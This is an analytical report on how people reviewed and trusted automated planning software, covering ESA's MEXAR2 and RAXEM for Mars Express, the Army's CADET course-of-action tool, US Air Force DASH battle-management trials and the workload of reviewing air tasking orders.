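The Rome group began work on the problem in November 2000, well before launch, and delivered a prototype called MEXAR in May 2002. Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues (2004), in *User Interaction with an Automated Solver*, report that ESOC staff were sceptical of a program that might hide its reasoning. The developers responded with what they called a "glass box". One panel showed the observations on a timeline, another plotted the level of each packet store against its capacity, and a third showed the dumps. Planners could see the level exceed capacity before the program made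 a plan and stay below it afterwards.

Cortellessa and colleagues write that these timelines were key to convincing ESOC staff that the program was solving exactly the problem they had. The prototype also showed its plans in tables, because planners were used to spreadsheets. Another screen let them save several plans and try to improve each one.

But the prototype did not go into operation. Cesta and colleagues say it remained a "nice demo" because they had no real spacecraft data to test it on. Rabenau and colleagues blame incomplete requirements and missing descriptions of how the program would exchange data with ESOC's other systems.

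During the flight to Mars and the first checks in orbit, planners scheduled all dumps by hand. They soon gave this up because of the workload and what Rabenau and colleagues call its "unlimited potential for error". They switched to a Visual Basic tool, in which they entered how much data to send from each instrument per day. The tool quickly produced a plan, but it didn't account for when the instruments recorded their data, so a store could overflow in the morning even if the daily total looked right. Planners usually had to adjust the amounts several times before a plan worked.

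When the Rome group contacted ESOC again in June 2004, the planners were seriously overloaded. This time the group had real data, and it delivered a working version of MEXAR2 within about three months. The planners compared it with their own semi-manual procedure for another three months, and it entered daily use in February 2005. MEXAR2 kept the old tool's file formats, so the planners didn't have to change the rest of their work, but it also read the recording times from the observation requests.

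Comparing the program's plans with their own probably did more to persuade the planners than the glass box interface had. They could see how the program handled periods they already knew, and the developers quickly fixed the faults they reported. By then the planners needed less detailed explanations from the program. Cesta and colleagues say that the first interface was meant to build trust in the whole approach, while the later one mainly gave planners access to the program's functions. This sequence is consistent with the comparison having mattered more, but nobody tested how much each feature contributed.

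The developers and usability experts also found faults in an intermediate version. It gave users too little feedback, used the developers' terminology instead of the planners', and lacked help and a necessary input screen. The developers say they fixed all the serious problems. They then observed and interviewed real users of the final version, and report that the users were satisfied.

In an earlier test of the prototype, Cortellessa and colleagues asked two doctoral students and two programmers to solve problems with it while thinking aloud. The participants liked the timelines but picked settings at random because the algorithms were so poorly described. None of the four was a mission planner, so the result is weak evidence about ESOC's staff. Still, someone who doesn't know what the settings do can generate several plans and have no good reason to prefer one.

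### Half the planning time and fewer losses

Rabenau and colleagues estimate that MEXAR2 cut the time spent on the dump planning cycle by about 50% compared with the previous tool. Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues put the saving at "up to 50%" in *MEXAR2 Support to Space Mission Planners* and add that staff no longer had to work overtime to finish plans. ESA's *Artificial intelligence boosts science from Mars* (2008) gives 50% but compares MEXAR2 with "the old manual method". ESA's photo caption *MEXAR2 in action* (2008) gives "over 50%".

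These are probably versions of one estimate by the planning team. No account gives the hours before and after, or the number of plans timed. A large saving is plausible because planners no longer had to adjust the daily amounts by hand. But Rabenau and colleagues attribute the saving to a clearer view of the whole process, including charts from a program that another team had written, so the algorithm may account for only part of it.

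In ESA's article, Alessandro Donati of ESOC says valuable data was still occasionally lost permanently under the earlier method. Fred Jansen, the mission manager, says MEXAR2 "largely eliminated" such losses. Neither official quantifies the losses.

Cesta and colleagues give figures for four periods in the first half of 2005, covering a total of 79 days and about 204 Gbit of data. MEXAR2's plans predicted no data loss in any of them, though some data could still have been lost if an instrument recorded more than expected. The hardest period used 80% of the available downlink capacity, while two of the others used about 20%. The developers don't report how much the old method would have lost on the same days. The hardest period began in mid-January, before MEXAR2 was in daily use, so the planners presumably had a plan of their own for at least part of it.

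ESA's *Mars Express* (2013), a set of slides on the mission's science operations, gives the closest thing to a measured loss. It reports a 98% data return, with less than 0.5% lost because of planning. At 50 to 100 Gbit a month, the planning loss would be at most 250 to 500 Mbit. There is no matching figure from before 2005, and operations had changed considerably by 2013. The mission had introduced a new science planning system in 2009 and had to redesign the way it sent commands after memory faults in 2011.

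Rabenau's account and the developers' evaluation agree on most points, but they are not independent. Two of the developers, Amedeo Cesta and Angelo Oddi, are co-authors of Rabenau's paper, and the developers refer readers to it for the full list of benefits. Rabenau's paper gives more detail on the work around the algorithm, such as the files it needed and the faults found in testing. It says that MEXAR2 made it possible to minimise losses, and that the algorithm also got data to Earth early, which the mission had never required.

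The developers claim more broadly that MEXAR2 produced better plans than the earlier tools and increased the scientific return. In a later article by both groups, *MEXAR2*, Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues (2007) write that the tool significantly increased the data return over the whole mission. Some increase is plausible, because a better plan wastes less of each downlink window. But Rabenau and colleagues explain that the spacecraft was already producing more data than planned, mainly because additional ground stations gave it more time to send them. The total volume of data therefore can't show how much MEXAR2 added.

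### Checking the uplink plans

Because MEXAR2 succeeded, ESOC asked the same group for an uplink planner. The spacecraft executed commands from an onboard timeline that could hold about 3,000 commands, and a typical command file contained 100 to 600. *Optimization Algorithms for Data Transmission Planning and Scheduling Problems* (Tresoldi, 2007) describes the main requirements: each file had to arrive before its first command was due, the timeline had to be kept from overflowing, and planners wanted a second uplink window on a different station pass in case the first attempt failed.

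The new planner, RAXEM, went into use in late summer 2007. In *Continuous Plan Management Support for Space Missions*, Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues evaluate it from the users' side and report that it saved four to six hours a week. Most of the remaining effort went into checking the proposed plan. After a small change, planners usually rechecked only the parts that were different. The program took about the same time for every problem, but people needed longer to check plans for harder problems, which had more files or fewer windows.

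Despite some initial scepticism, planners stopped using the option to plan the uplink by hand, but they did ask for more control. According to Bernardi, Cesta and Cortellessa in *Deploying RAXEM 2*, users wanted the next version to let them override the program's choice of times and to warn them if their own choice might cause a problem. They also asked for a searchable history of everything sent to the spacecraft and a record of which engineer had done what.

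The developers added an option that kept backup windows free of other files, so that one failed transmission would not disrupt the rest of the plan. They left it off by default because such failures were rare and protecting the backup windows delayed other files, which planners might like less. Users estimated that the new version reduced their workload from about five hours to less than one.

### Rejected plans and errors found in review

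None of these accounts records how many generated plans the planners rejected or describes a specific error that a planner found in a plan before sending it. ESOC's planners wrote anomaly reports when they tested each new version of MEXAR2, which shows that they found faults in the software. Rabenau and colleagues don't say how many faults there were or whether any would have caused data loss.

The best-documented case of a person improving a generated plan comes from a test of RAXEM 2. Bernardi and colleagues gave it 59 command files from February 2008. Four could not arrive in time under any plan, and six others had to go up in the first window. The program fitted in only five of the six. It had scheduled three of them with full confirmation, which requires the ground to wait until the spacecraft has stored the commands. A user could switch those three to an earlier acknowledgement, making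 room for the sixth file. The ground would then not know whether the spacecraft had stored the commands correctly.

In this case, the program marked the missing file as unplanned, so the user knew where to look. A plan with a wrong forecast and no reported losses would be much harder to question. The lack of recorded rejections could mean that the plans were good, or that planners accepted some poor ones, as people have done in experiments with planning software.

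There is slightly more evidence of software catching people's mistakes. Cesta and colleagues say that after RAXEM's introduction, nobody left out a file or sent one twice by mistake, which had occasionally happened when engineers filled in forms for files with long, similar names. Bernardi and colleagues add that RAXEM 2's warnings sometimes stopped operators from making changes that would have caused an uplink to fail, but they don't say how often this happened either.

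## Judging generated military courses of action

Military staffs can't score plans by a single number, as ESOC's planners could when they compared downlink plans by how much data each one lost, because the outcome of an attack depends partly on the enemy. Instead, they compare several courses of action (COAs) and discuss how the enemy might respond to each. Early planning software filled in the details of a COA that a commander had already sketched. In recent US Air Force experiments, software has also proposed the COAs.

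### From a commander's sketch to orders

According to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), a US Army commander typically develops at least three courses of action. Each consists of a sketch on a map and a short written statement, such as an instruction for a task force to attack along a named route and destroy an enemy battalion. The options might differ in which unit makes the main attack or in how they use the terrain.

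The staff then works out each option in detail by assigning tasks to units, choosing routes, and estimating losses and supplies. It also wargames each option, which means going through it step by step against the enemy's most likely or most dangerous plan. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) estimate in *AI on the Battlefield* that this work takes two to eight hours for a brigade's planning staff of four or five officers, who often work in a tent with paper maps under acetate sheets.

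The officers record the result in a synchronization matrix, a table with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and supply down the side. The commander compares the wargames and approves one option, which the staff then turns into orders.

Officers use the matrix to check whether an option is feasible and where units have to coordinate. Kott and colleagues stress that it is not a script for the battle. An entry can turn out wrong during the fighting even if the plan was good, so errors in a military plan are harder to count than lost data.

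### Planners from the ARPA/Rome initiative

In the 1990s, the US defence research agency ARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory ran a joint planning initiative that supported O-Plan2, the shared-agenda planner from Edinburgh, and SIPE-2, which searched for actions that would lead from the present situation to a goal. Kott and colleagues write that developers had loosely linked SIPE-2 to a separate scheduler called OPIS. SIPE-2 could also work with other programs that monitored a plan and repaired it when events did not go as planned.

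Separating planning from scheduling causes problems in a battle plan. Suppose a battalion takes a longer route to avoid being seen. It arrives later and burns more fuel, so it may need a resupply stop. By then the enemy may already hold the objective, and the battalion would have to attack a position it was only supposed to occupy. Kott and colleagues decided against SIPE-2 for Army planning because it had limited links with scheduling and routing and no built-in way to reason about an enemy.

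A person still had to decide what the enemy was likely to do. AIAI's *Decide on enemy's most likely course of action*, a page from the initiative's model of air campaign planning, assigns this decision to the whole planning staff. Operations officers typically take the lead because they have more practice thinking about intent, and they consult intelligence officers. One contributor to the model thought the staff should work through best and worst cases. If an automated planner uses the staff's answer as an input, a reviewer has to question the staff's assumption about the enemy as well as the plan based on it.

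### How CADET filled in the details

Kott and colleagues built CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, to automate the most time-consuming part of the staff's work. An officer entered the commander's sketch and statement, typically 2 to 20 high-level tasks for 5 to 50 units, and the expected enemy activities. About 20 seconds later, a laptop displayed a plan of up to 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, supplies and losses.

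CADET expanded the plan 10 to 20 activities at a time, starting with the most urgent and most constrained. It chose routes, scheduled the new activities and estimated losses before expanding the next batch, so a long detour could affect later decisions.

CADET handles the enemy with a rule of thumb from Army staff work: action, reaction, counteraction. For example, one brigade may be due to pass through another's lines at 06:00, when the two will be crowded together and vulnerable to artillery. If the enemy has guns within range, CADET adds an enemy bombardment that starts between 05:30 and 05:45. It then adds two friendly activities in response, locating the guns and firing back at them.

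The program stopped after the counteraction. Kott and colleagues found that going further added detail without making the plan more useful, since each step depended on guesses about the steps before it. The program also followed a single line of events instead of comparing several enemy replies. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that it could pick a reaction that an intelligent enemy would avoid, which would make a large part of the plan wrong. The times and supplies in such a plan could still add up, so a reviewer would have to notice that the plan assumed a foolish enemy reaction.

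The loss estimates also depended on judgements that the matrix did not show. CADET calculated the attacker's rate of personnel losses as

*K* × *a* × (*D* × *t* × *p* ÷ *A*)^0.41

where *A* and *D* are the strengths of the attacker and defender, *t* describes the terrain, *a* and *p* describe the two sides' postures, and *K* is a constant. Doubling the attacking force cuts its loss rate by about a quarter. If the terrain favours the defender by a factor of 1.5 and the model has it as 1, real losses will be about 18% higher than the estimate. The developers had calibrated the calculation against the estimates of military professionals.

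CADET almost never undid an earlier choice. If it couldn't satisfy a constraint, it finished the plan anyway and highlighted the violation. Kott and colleagues had found that officers could often get around a violation using knowledge the program lacked, or would accept the risk to achieve the objective. Sometimes the violation showed that the commander's original sketch needed to change. MAPGEN, by contrast, never let a rover operator keep an invalid plan.

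Officers could also have CADET expand the plan in small batches and intervene along the way, but they typically did this only a few times before letting it produce the whole plan at once. Rover operators, by contrast, avoided "plan everything". The two groups likely differed because CADET's users had already given it the plan's main idea, so they could still explain the overall plan to a commander.

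### Nine officers grade the plans

Kott and colleagues compared CADET with human staffs on five brigade attacks from earlier military exercises. They had the original sketches and the matrices that the staffs had written by hand. CADET produced a new matrix from each sketch, and a retired Army officer edited it, changing or deleting no more than 2–3% of the entries.

The researchers then made two versions of every matrix, for a total of 20 packages. One version looked handmade, with spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms, and the other looked machine-made. Nine Army and Marine officers, mostly on active duty, each graded four packages without knowing how the plans were produced. They gave one grade for correctness and feasibility, one for completeness, and one comparing the plan with typical Army work. A grade of 5 meant typical quality.

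CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues also give averages for the undisguised versions, 4.4 for CADET and 3.9 for the staffs. The two approximate values below are calculated from these averages, assuming both versions carried equal weight.

| Who made the plan | Handmade look | Machine-made look | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
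| Human staff | 3.9 | About 4.9 | 4.4 |
| CADET, with light editing | About 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The staffs' plans apparently scored a full point higher after the researchers tidied them up without changing the content. That gain is five times the gap between CADET and the staffs. Much of it may be due to chance, since each package had fewer than two graders on average, but chance could just as easily hide a real difference between CADET and the staffs. Nine officers graded four packages each, for a total of 36 gradings, or about 18 per side. With grades this scattered, the test could easily have missed a true difference of a point in either direction.

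The result is therefore good evidence that CADET's plans were not obviously worse, and weaker evidence that they were equally good. The officers also graded the plans as documents, and nobody tested them against an opponent, so a high grade meant that a plan looked right to an experienced officer. Some judges marked CADET down for its large, detailed matrices because they thought a human staff had wasted its time on them.

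The difference in time is much larger. Each CADET plan took less than two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of review and editing, or about 0.4 person-hours in total. Kott and colleagues put the manual process at 16 person-hours, based on estimates by people who had taken part in or observed similar exercises. They call the improvement almost two orders of magnitude, but these figures give a factor of 40. They also left out the time needed to enter the sketch, because they expected staffs to receive it in digital form.

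### Officers try the software at Fort Leavenworth

An earlier experiment at an Army laboratory in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, included the work of entering the sketch. Rasch and colleagues combined CADET with drawing and text tools and gave the package to eight officers with 11 to 23 years of service. After four hours of training, the officers split into two groups of four. One group planned a brigade operation by hand while the other used the software. The next day the groups swapped methods and planned a similar operation. Kott and colleagues later described two teams of eight, but Rasch worked at the laboratory that ran the experiment, so the smaller number is more likely to be correct.

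The officers who used the software changed about 10–15% of the entries in the matrix, several times the share that the retired officer changed in the grading study. Rasch and colleagues took the small number of changes to mean that the officers agreed with most of the plan. But they report that the officers had trouble understanding the matrix, even though its format was familiar. An officer who can't follow an entry may leave it alone, so an unchanged entry doesn't always mean the officer agreed with it.

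Rasch and colleagues suggested that a synchronization matrix is mainly shorthand for the writer's own thinking. An officer who writes "shift fires" at 02:15 remembers the discussion behind it, while an officer who reads it in a generated plan has only the words. They thought the software needed to show the plan as an animation.

The officers also wanted to change the matrix and have the software update the sketch to match. The software couldn't do this, so an edited matrix could end up different from the course of action the commander had seen.

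When the researchers wargamed the plans, both methods gave roughly the same estimates of mission time and friendly losses. The agreement is less impressive where CADET did the wargaming, because its developers had tuned its loss estimates to match those of professionals. Rasch and colleagues made no statistical claims, because they had run too few trials and could not separate the effect of the software from differences between the groups. They expected the software to save several hours, almost all of them in detailed planning. Entering the sketch might take as long as drawing it by hand.

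Some officers had worried that software would make plans predictable to the enemy. Rasch and colleagues saw no sign of this, and pointed out that the officers had drawn the courses of action themselves. Their finding does not apply to software that also generates the course of action.

### DASH-2 and the cloudy target

The US Air Force began testing such software in 2025, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week round, companies and a military team write software for part of the work of air battle managers, who direct forces during an operation. The battle managers then try it in a simulated fight. The first round concerned which actions were possible and permissible against a given target or other object. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that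 the average time to make a decision fell sevenfold.

The DASH-2 wargame in July 2025 dealt with choosing a weapon for a target. This often means finding a combination, such as two aircraft with different weapons, a third to gather intelligence and a data link between them. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes how the software read each task and gave the battle manager a ranked list of options, often with reasons for the ranking.

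*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than a battle manager could read during a fight. In practice, the ranking determines which solutions a person considers, so the share of valid plans near the top of the list matters more than the share among all 6,000. Henley gives no separate figure for the top of the list.

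Officials have given different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times as fast as people. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, said people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from Claude's figures that the software produced 400 times as many plans per second. Ohlund's lower figure may include the time a person took to use the recommendations, which would make it more useful.

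Henley describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance but gives no error rate for either. Changing a single algorithm in one company's program would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of the invalid recommendations had the same cause. A long list of options offers little protection against such a fault, because all of them can contain it.

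In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gives the example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. The weapon exists, the aircraft can carry it and the target is in range, so the plan looks sound to anyone who doesn't think about the clouds. This error is an unmodeled constraint rather than a hallucination, the headline's term, because the software left out a real condition and didn't invent anything.

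General Claude concluded that people would have to check the viability of generated plans for the foreseeable future. He blamed the errors partly on the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in all the checks, and he expected later versions to account for factors such as weather. He also thought a person should decide whether an action was right, even if software did most of the planning. Better software could reduce the need for viability checks without affecting this second reason for human review.

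His conclusion depends on reviewers being able to recognise a subtle error. DASH-2 included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The software could suggest a satellite where he would have thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, but a battle manager who doesn't know what the satellite can do also has difficulty judging whether the suggestion would work.

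### DASH-3 and the figure of 97%

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to full courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, fuel, routes and timing. Six companies and a military team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best system's recommendations were viable and tactically valid. People working without the software typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

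| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to a target | Build a complete course of action |
| Time for people alone | About 16 minutes for three options | About 19 minutes |
| Time for software | About 8 seconds for ten options | Under a minute |
| Valid options, people alone | No figure | 48% |
| Valid options, software | About 70% for one company | 97% for the best system |
| Valid options after human review | No figure | No figure |

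The comparison is between the best machine and people in general. The headline figure would still be 97% if the other systems had scored 60%. Henley gives neither the software's average score nor the best human team's score. Picking the highest of several results also tends to favour a lucky system, especially if there were few plans. A score of 97% could mean 29 valid plans out of 30 or 291 out of 300. With only 30 plans, the system's true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%.

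Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies the judges, defines "viable and tactically valid", or reports whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Kott and colleagues had hidden the source of the plans from their judges.

The definition could change the result considerably. If a plan has the right aircraft and route but leaves out a tanker that one aircraft needs to get home, a strict judge would fail it, while a lenient one might expect the operator to add the tanker. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the generated plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Such plans might pass only a lenient test. The definition also affects the people's score, since an officer who ran out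 of time could easily have left out a supporting aircraft.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. The operators had about 20 pages to read beforehand and then an hour to solve problems involving several services. Most had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the performance data they knew, and often forgot or misremembered the new figures under pressure.

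The software started with the same briefing documents, but staff at the company behind the 97% result had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. This preparation is a legitimate part of building a planner, but the comparison of 19 minutes with less than a minute leaves out the human work it took. In a real operation, someone would have to repeat some of that work whenever the information changed.

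Even so, the best system probably did better than these operators on these problems. The gap of 49 percentage points is large, and a program that can look up every missile's range has an advantage over someone who read the figures that week. The result is weaker evidence of how experienced staff would do with familiar equipment and data. Ohlund himself said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

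DASH-3 also did little to resolve the problem General Claude had described from DASH-2. Henley says the simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. In *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, told SIGNAL Media that including weather was important to the experiment. The two accounts are compatible. However, responding to an announced closure is a much easier test than noticing unprompted that cloud will blind a sensor.

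Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH-3, which is reassuring about invented facts but does not rule out omissions. General Claude drew his conclusion while DASH-3 was still under way, so he was not responding to its results.

The 97% weakens his case for human checking, because the best system made few errors by the judges' standard. But at the volume of DASH-2, an error rate of 3% would still put 180 bad plans among 6,000. The operators' own score of 48% also complicates his case. Spotting a flaw in a finished plan may be easier than writing a good plan, but people who struggled to produce valid plans are not obviously the right people to find the software's last few errors. Measuring this would require giving operators a mixture of valid and invalid plans and counting how many they rejected. None of the published DASH results includes such a count.

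### Chained tools and the 2026 trials

In May 2026, the Air Force tested several tools together in an experiment called MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the first program recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and the third added the supporting forces needed to build a course of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between programs from different companies.

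A mistake early in the sequence can make every later step wrong. If each of the three programs is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 73% of the time. At 97% each, all three are right about 91% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the final course of action may also have trouble telling which program caused an error.

Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the software. That is about ten minutes per task. The team also had another week of practice, so the software may not account for all of the improvement.

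Battle managers in MASH had instructions to look for weaknesses in the software's decisions, and the developers sat directly behind them to make corrections. This arrangement is a good way to find faults during development, but Henley doesn't report how many the battle managers found. Frost reported a remarkable increase in the number and quality of the courses of action during the second week. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of the data was still under way, and gives no viability figures.

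Ohlund also explained that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and instead prepares options for a general who has that authority. The general then chooses from a shortlist that the battle manager may have built from the software's ranking, so an option that the software ranked too low might never reach either of them.

Ohlund expects software to take on more of this selection. In what he calls "human-in-the-loop", a person helps build the options. In "human-on-the-loop", the computer recommends, prioritises and sequences them, and the person makes some final decisions. Others often use "human-on-the-loop" to describe a person who can only veto a machine's action. Ohlund's version still requires a person's approval, but that person has had less part in forming the plan.

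Another DASH round followed in July 2026, with tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Software measured the battle managers' process with and without the new tools, and showed them and the developers the results immediately. Henley gives no viability rates for this round either. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which commanders must weigh one risk against another. On such problems, two experienced judges could disagree about a plan without either being wrong, so the percentage of plans rated valid would depend heavily on which judges the organisers asked.

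## Air tasking orders and the growth of review work

The DASH trials dealt with a few targets or one course of action at a time. An air headquarters has to fit a whole day's flights into a single plan, the air tasking order (ATO), because the aircraft depend on one another. A bomber may need a tanker, an escort and a route clear of friendly missile batteries, and a different specialist may be responsible for each.

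### From guidance to assessment

*The Tasking Cycle*, a U.S. Air Force doctrine document, divides air tasking into six stages. Commanders set objectives and give guidance. Staff develop the targets, then work out which weapons each one needs and allocate aircraft. Staff then produce and distribute the air tasking order, flying units plan and carry out their missions, and analysts assess the results.

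The master air attack plan comes before the air tasking order. In the 1991 Gulf War, the plan listed targets, times over target and types of aircraft. The order added details that crews needed, such as call signs, electronic identification codes and refuelling times.

The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) gives the timetable that the American air headquarters in Riyadh set up in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The times below are local.

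| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 12:00 | Planners meet, then discuss targets and the division of sorties with the other services |
| Day 1, 15:30 | The air commander approves the guidance and the share of effort for each kind of mission |
| Day 1, 20:00 | Deadline for the Army's target requests |
| Day 1, midnight | Intelligence specialists finish validating targets and suggesting aircraft and weapons |
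| Day 2, 09:30 | A night team submits its allocation of aircraft to the commander |
| Day 2, 11:00 | Planners stop accepting changes |
| Day 2, 12:00–15:00 | The headquarters publishes the order |
| Day 3, 04:00 | The order takes effect for 24 hours |

Planning began 40 hours before each air tasking order took effect. The staff handled three orders at any time, with one in execution, one in production and one in planning. Flying units had at least 13 hours to plan their own missions.

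People reviewed the plan at several of these steps. The commander gave his second approval before the fighter staff had completed the order, so he presumably did not see every detail the crews received.

### Producing an order and planning its content

Software can produce an air tasking order without planning any of the missions in it. Suppose a planner decides that four F-16s will meet a tanker at 05:20 and bomb a bridge at 06:15. A production program puts these decisions into the required format and sends them to the right base. An automated planner would choose the F-16s, the tanker and the times itself. A reviewer can check the production program's output against the planner's worksheet, but has to judge whether the automated planner's choices are good.

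The Gulf War system automated little beyond delivery. People chose the targets, aircraft and times. Staff then typed the completed order into the Computer Assisted Force Management System (CAFMS), which transmitted it to the units. Delivery sometimes failed. The Navy tried at least five ways to get the order to its carriers, and the fastest was to fly a copy out.

The Contingency Theater Automated Planning System (CTAPS), a set of planning applications, replaced CAFMS. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS) as the planned replacement for CTAPS. TBMCS was meant to help an air commander plan, direct and control all air operations in a theatre.

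TBMCS failed its first operational tests. Collens, in *Theater Battle Management Core System*, blames strong pressure to deploy it quickly and a lack of formal requirements and oversight. Its developers also could not test it in realistic conditions. The military introduced it in 2000. Nextgov's *Air combat C2 made easier* (2002) reports that the Defense Department then made it the official system for all its commands conducting air operations.

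Staff used TBMCS to build the air tasking order. *Air battle management system honored* (Paone) notes that people often called it the "engine" of the air operations center. But *Theater Battle Management Core System Systems Engineering Case Study* (Collens and Krause, 2005) describes it as supporting planners and decision makers, which suggests that people still decided what went into the order.

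TBMCS needed a large staff. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud*, Colonel Frederick Coleman, who commanded the air operations center for the Middle East, said that a misplaced comma could crash the entire system. A correctly typed entry for the wrong target would presumably not crash it, so a person would have to notice the error.

The Air Force's software unit, Kessel Run, developed a replacement called KRADOS, which DefenseScoop (2023) describes as a set of nine applications. According to Volpe (2021), it automates planning functions that staff used to do by hand or in stand-alone tools. AFCENT, the US air command for the Middle East, used it to plan and execute a master air attack plan. A related program, Jigsaw, streamlines the planning of refuelling tankers. Jigsaw therefore supports decisions about what the order contains, such as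 which tanker refuels which flight, as well as the work of producing it.

The center at Al Udeid in Qatar switched from TBMCS to KRADOS on 20 November 2022. Kessel Run's *AFCENT’s 609th CAOC shifts to user-focused software suite* says this was the first time the center had built and flown its orders without the older system. Lieutenant General Greg Guillot, who led AFCENT in 2021, said that improving the process made the command more efficient. His judgement dates from the software's introduction and doesn't separate time saved on typing from time saved on planning. The accounts show software taking over parts of the planning rather than generating a whole order for people to approve.

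### Three thousand sorties a day

By the time fighting began in January 1991, airspace managers were separating 3,000 sorties a day. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, and several aircraft often fly a mission together, so there were fewer missions than sorties. The aircraft had to share the sky with refuelling orbits, missile zones, helicopter routes and other reserved areas. The counts in the U.S. Air Force survey add up to more than 1,150 areas, not counting the Navy's missile zones. Comparing every sortie with every area would take about 3.5 million checks a day.

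The air tasking order for 1 December 1990, more than six weeks before the Gulf War, covered a day of training and alert duty, but it already took up 37 sections as a military message.

In the wartime timetable, Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, the chief attack planner, handed over his attack plan at about 20:00. A night team finished the detailed worksheets by 04:30, and other staff added their parts by 14:00. Headquarters sent out the order by 18:00, about 22 hours after planners had settled the main targets, times and aircraft. The order took effect at 05:00 the next morning, which gave flying units 11 hours' notice.

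Specialists in each type of aircraft reviewed the plan for their own units. Deptula recalled that they would tell him if an attack package contained "something stupid". The night team chose exact aim points, grouped aircraft into packages and gave the plan a "sanity check". These accounts show who reviewed the plan, but not how many mistakes the reviewers found.

Some mistakes arose in turning the plan into the order. Deptula's group and the intelligence staff used different numbering systems for targets. When planners matched the two systems incorrectly, units were unsure which targets to attack, and planners were unsure whether anyone had attacked them.

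Changes also caused trouble because the missions were closely linked. If a strike left half an hour late, its escorts and tanker might have to wait, and the next flight due at that tanker might then be short of fuel. Major General John Corder, the director of operations, said that even a few changes to the attack plan in December 1990 took a week to work through. Planners were surprised that there were not four or five mid-air collisions with tankers on the first day of the war, so they evidently knew that their checks had left a lot of congestion in the plan. Pilots and controllers could still keep aircraft apart in flight, so the lack of collisions does not prove that the order was free of conflicts.

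The staff had about five months to prepare the first two days. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, the air commander, would not let them write a complete order for the third, because he wanted them to learn to react to events. The survey describes rampant confusion among the staff who had to turn the third day's attack plan into an order once the war had begun. Horner thought the quality of planning dropped for three or four days before it became very good again.

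By then the staff also accepted changes at any time, although the original timetable had closed the order at 11:00. Late changes let planners use new intelligence but left less time to check the effects on other missions. Representatives of the flying units suggested that changes by Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who ran the planning, had caused confusion. Horner knew about these changes and believed they did not harm the war effort. The changes could have confused units and still sent them to better targets.

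### 2.4 minutes per mission

Suppose ten people have 12 hours to review an order with 3,000 missions. If nobody takes a break, each mission gets 2.4 minutes of one reviewer's time. A reviewer might confirm in that time that the weapon suits the target, but tracing the mission's tanker, escort and route through the rest of the order would take much longer.

A set of *n* missions contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,498,500 pairs for 3,000 missions. At one second per pair, the ten reviewers would each need about 125 hours to check them all. If the order doubles to 6,000 missions, the reviewers have 1.2 minutes per mission, and the number of pairs roughly quadruples to about 18 million. Returning to the original time per mission would require 20 reviewers, and returning to the original time per pair would require about 40.

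Almost all of these pairs are harmless, because the flights are hours or hundreds of kilometres apart. Deconfliction software looks for the exceptions by comparing times, positions and altitudes. One simple method divides the day's airspace into blocks and compares only missions in the same block. If the 3,000 missions are spread evenly over 25 areas and 24 hours, with each mission in one block, every block contains five missions and ten pairs. The program then compares 6,000 pairs instead of 4.5 million. Real flights cross several blocks and crowd around tankers and targets, so the number would be higher, but a computer could still handle it. People only have to examine the pairs that come too close.

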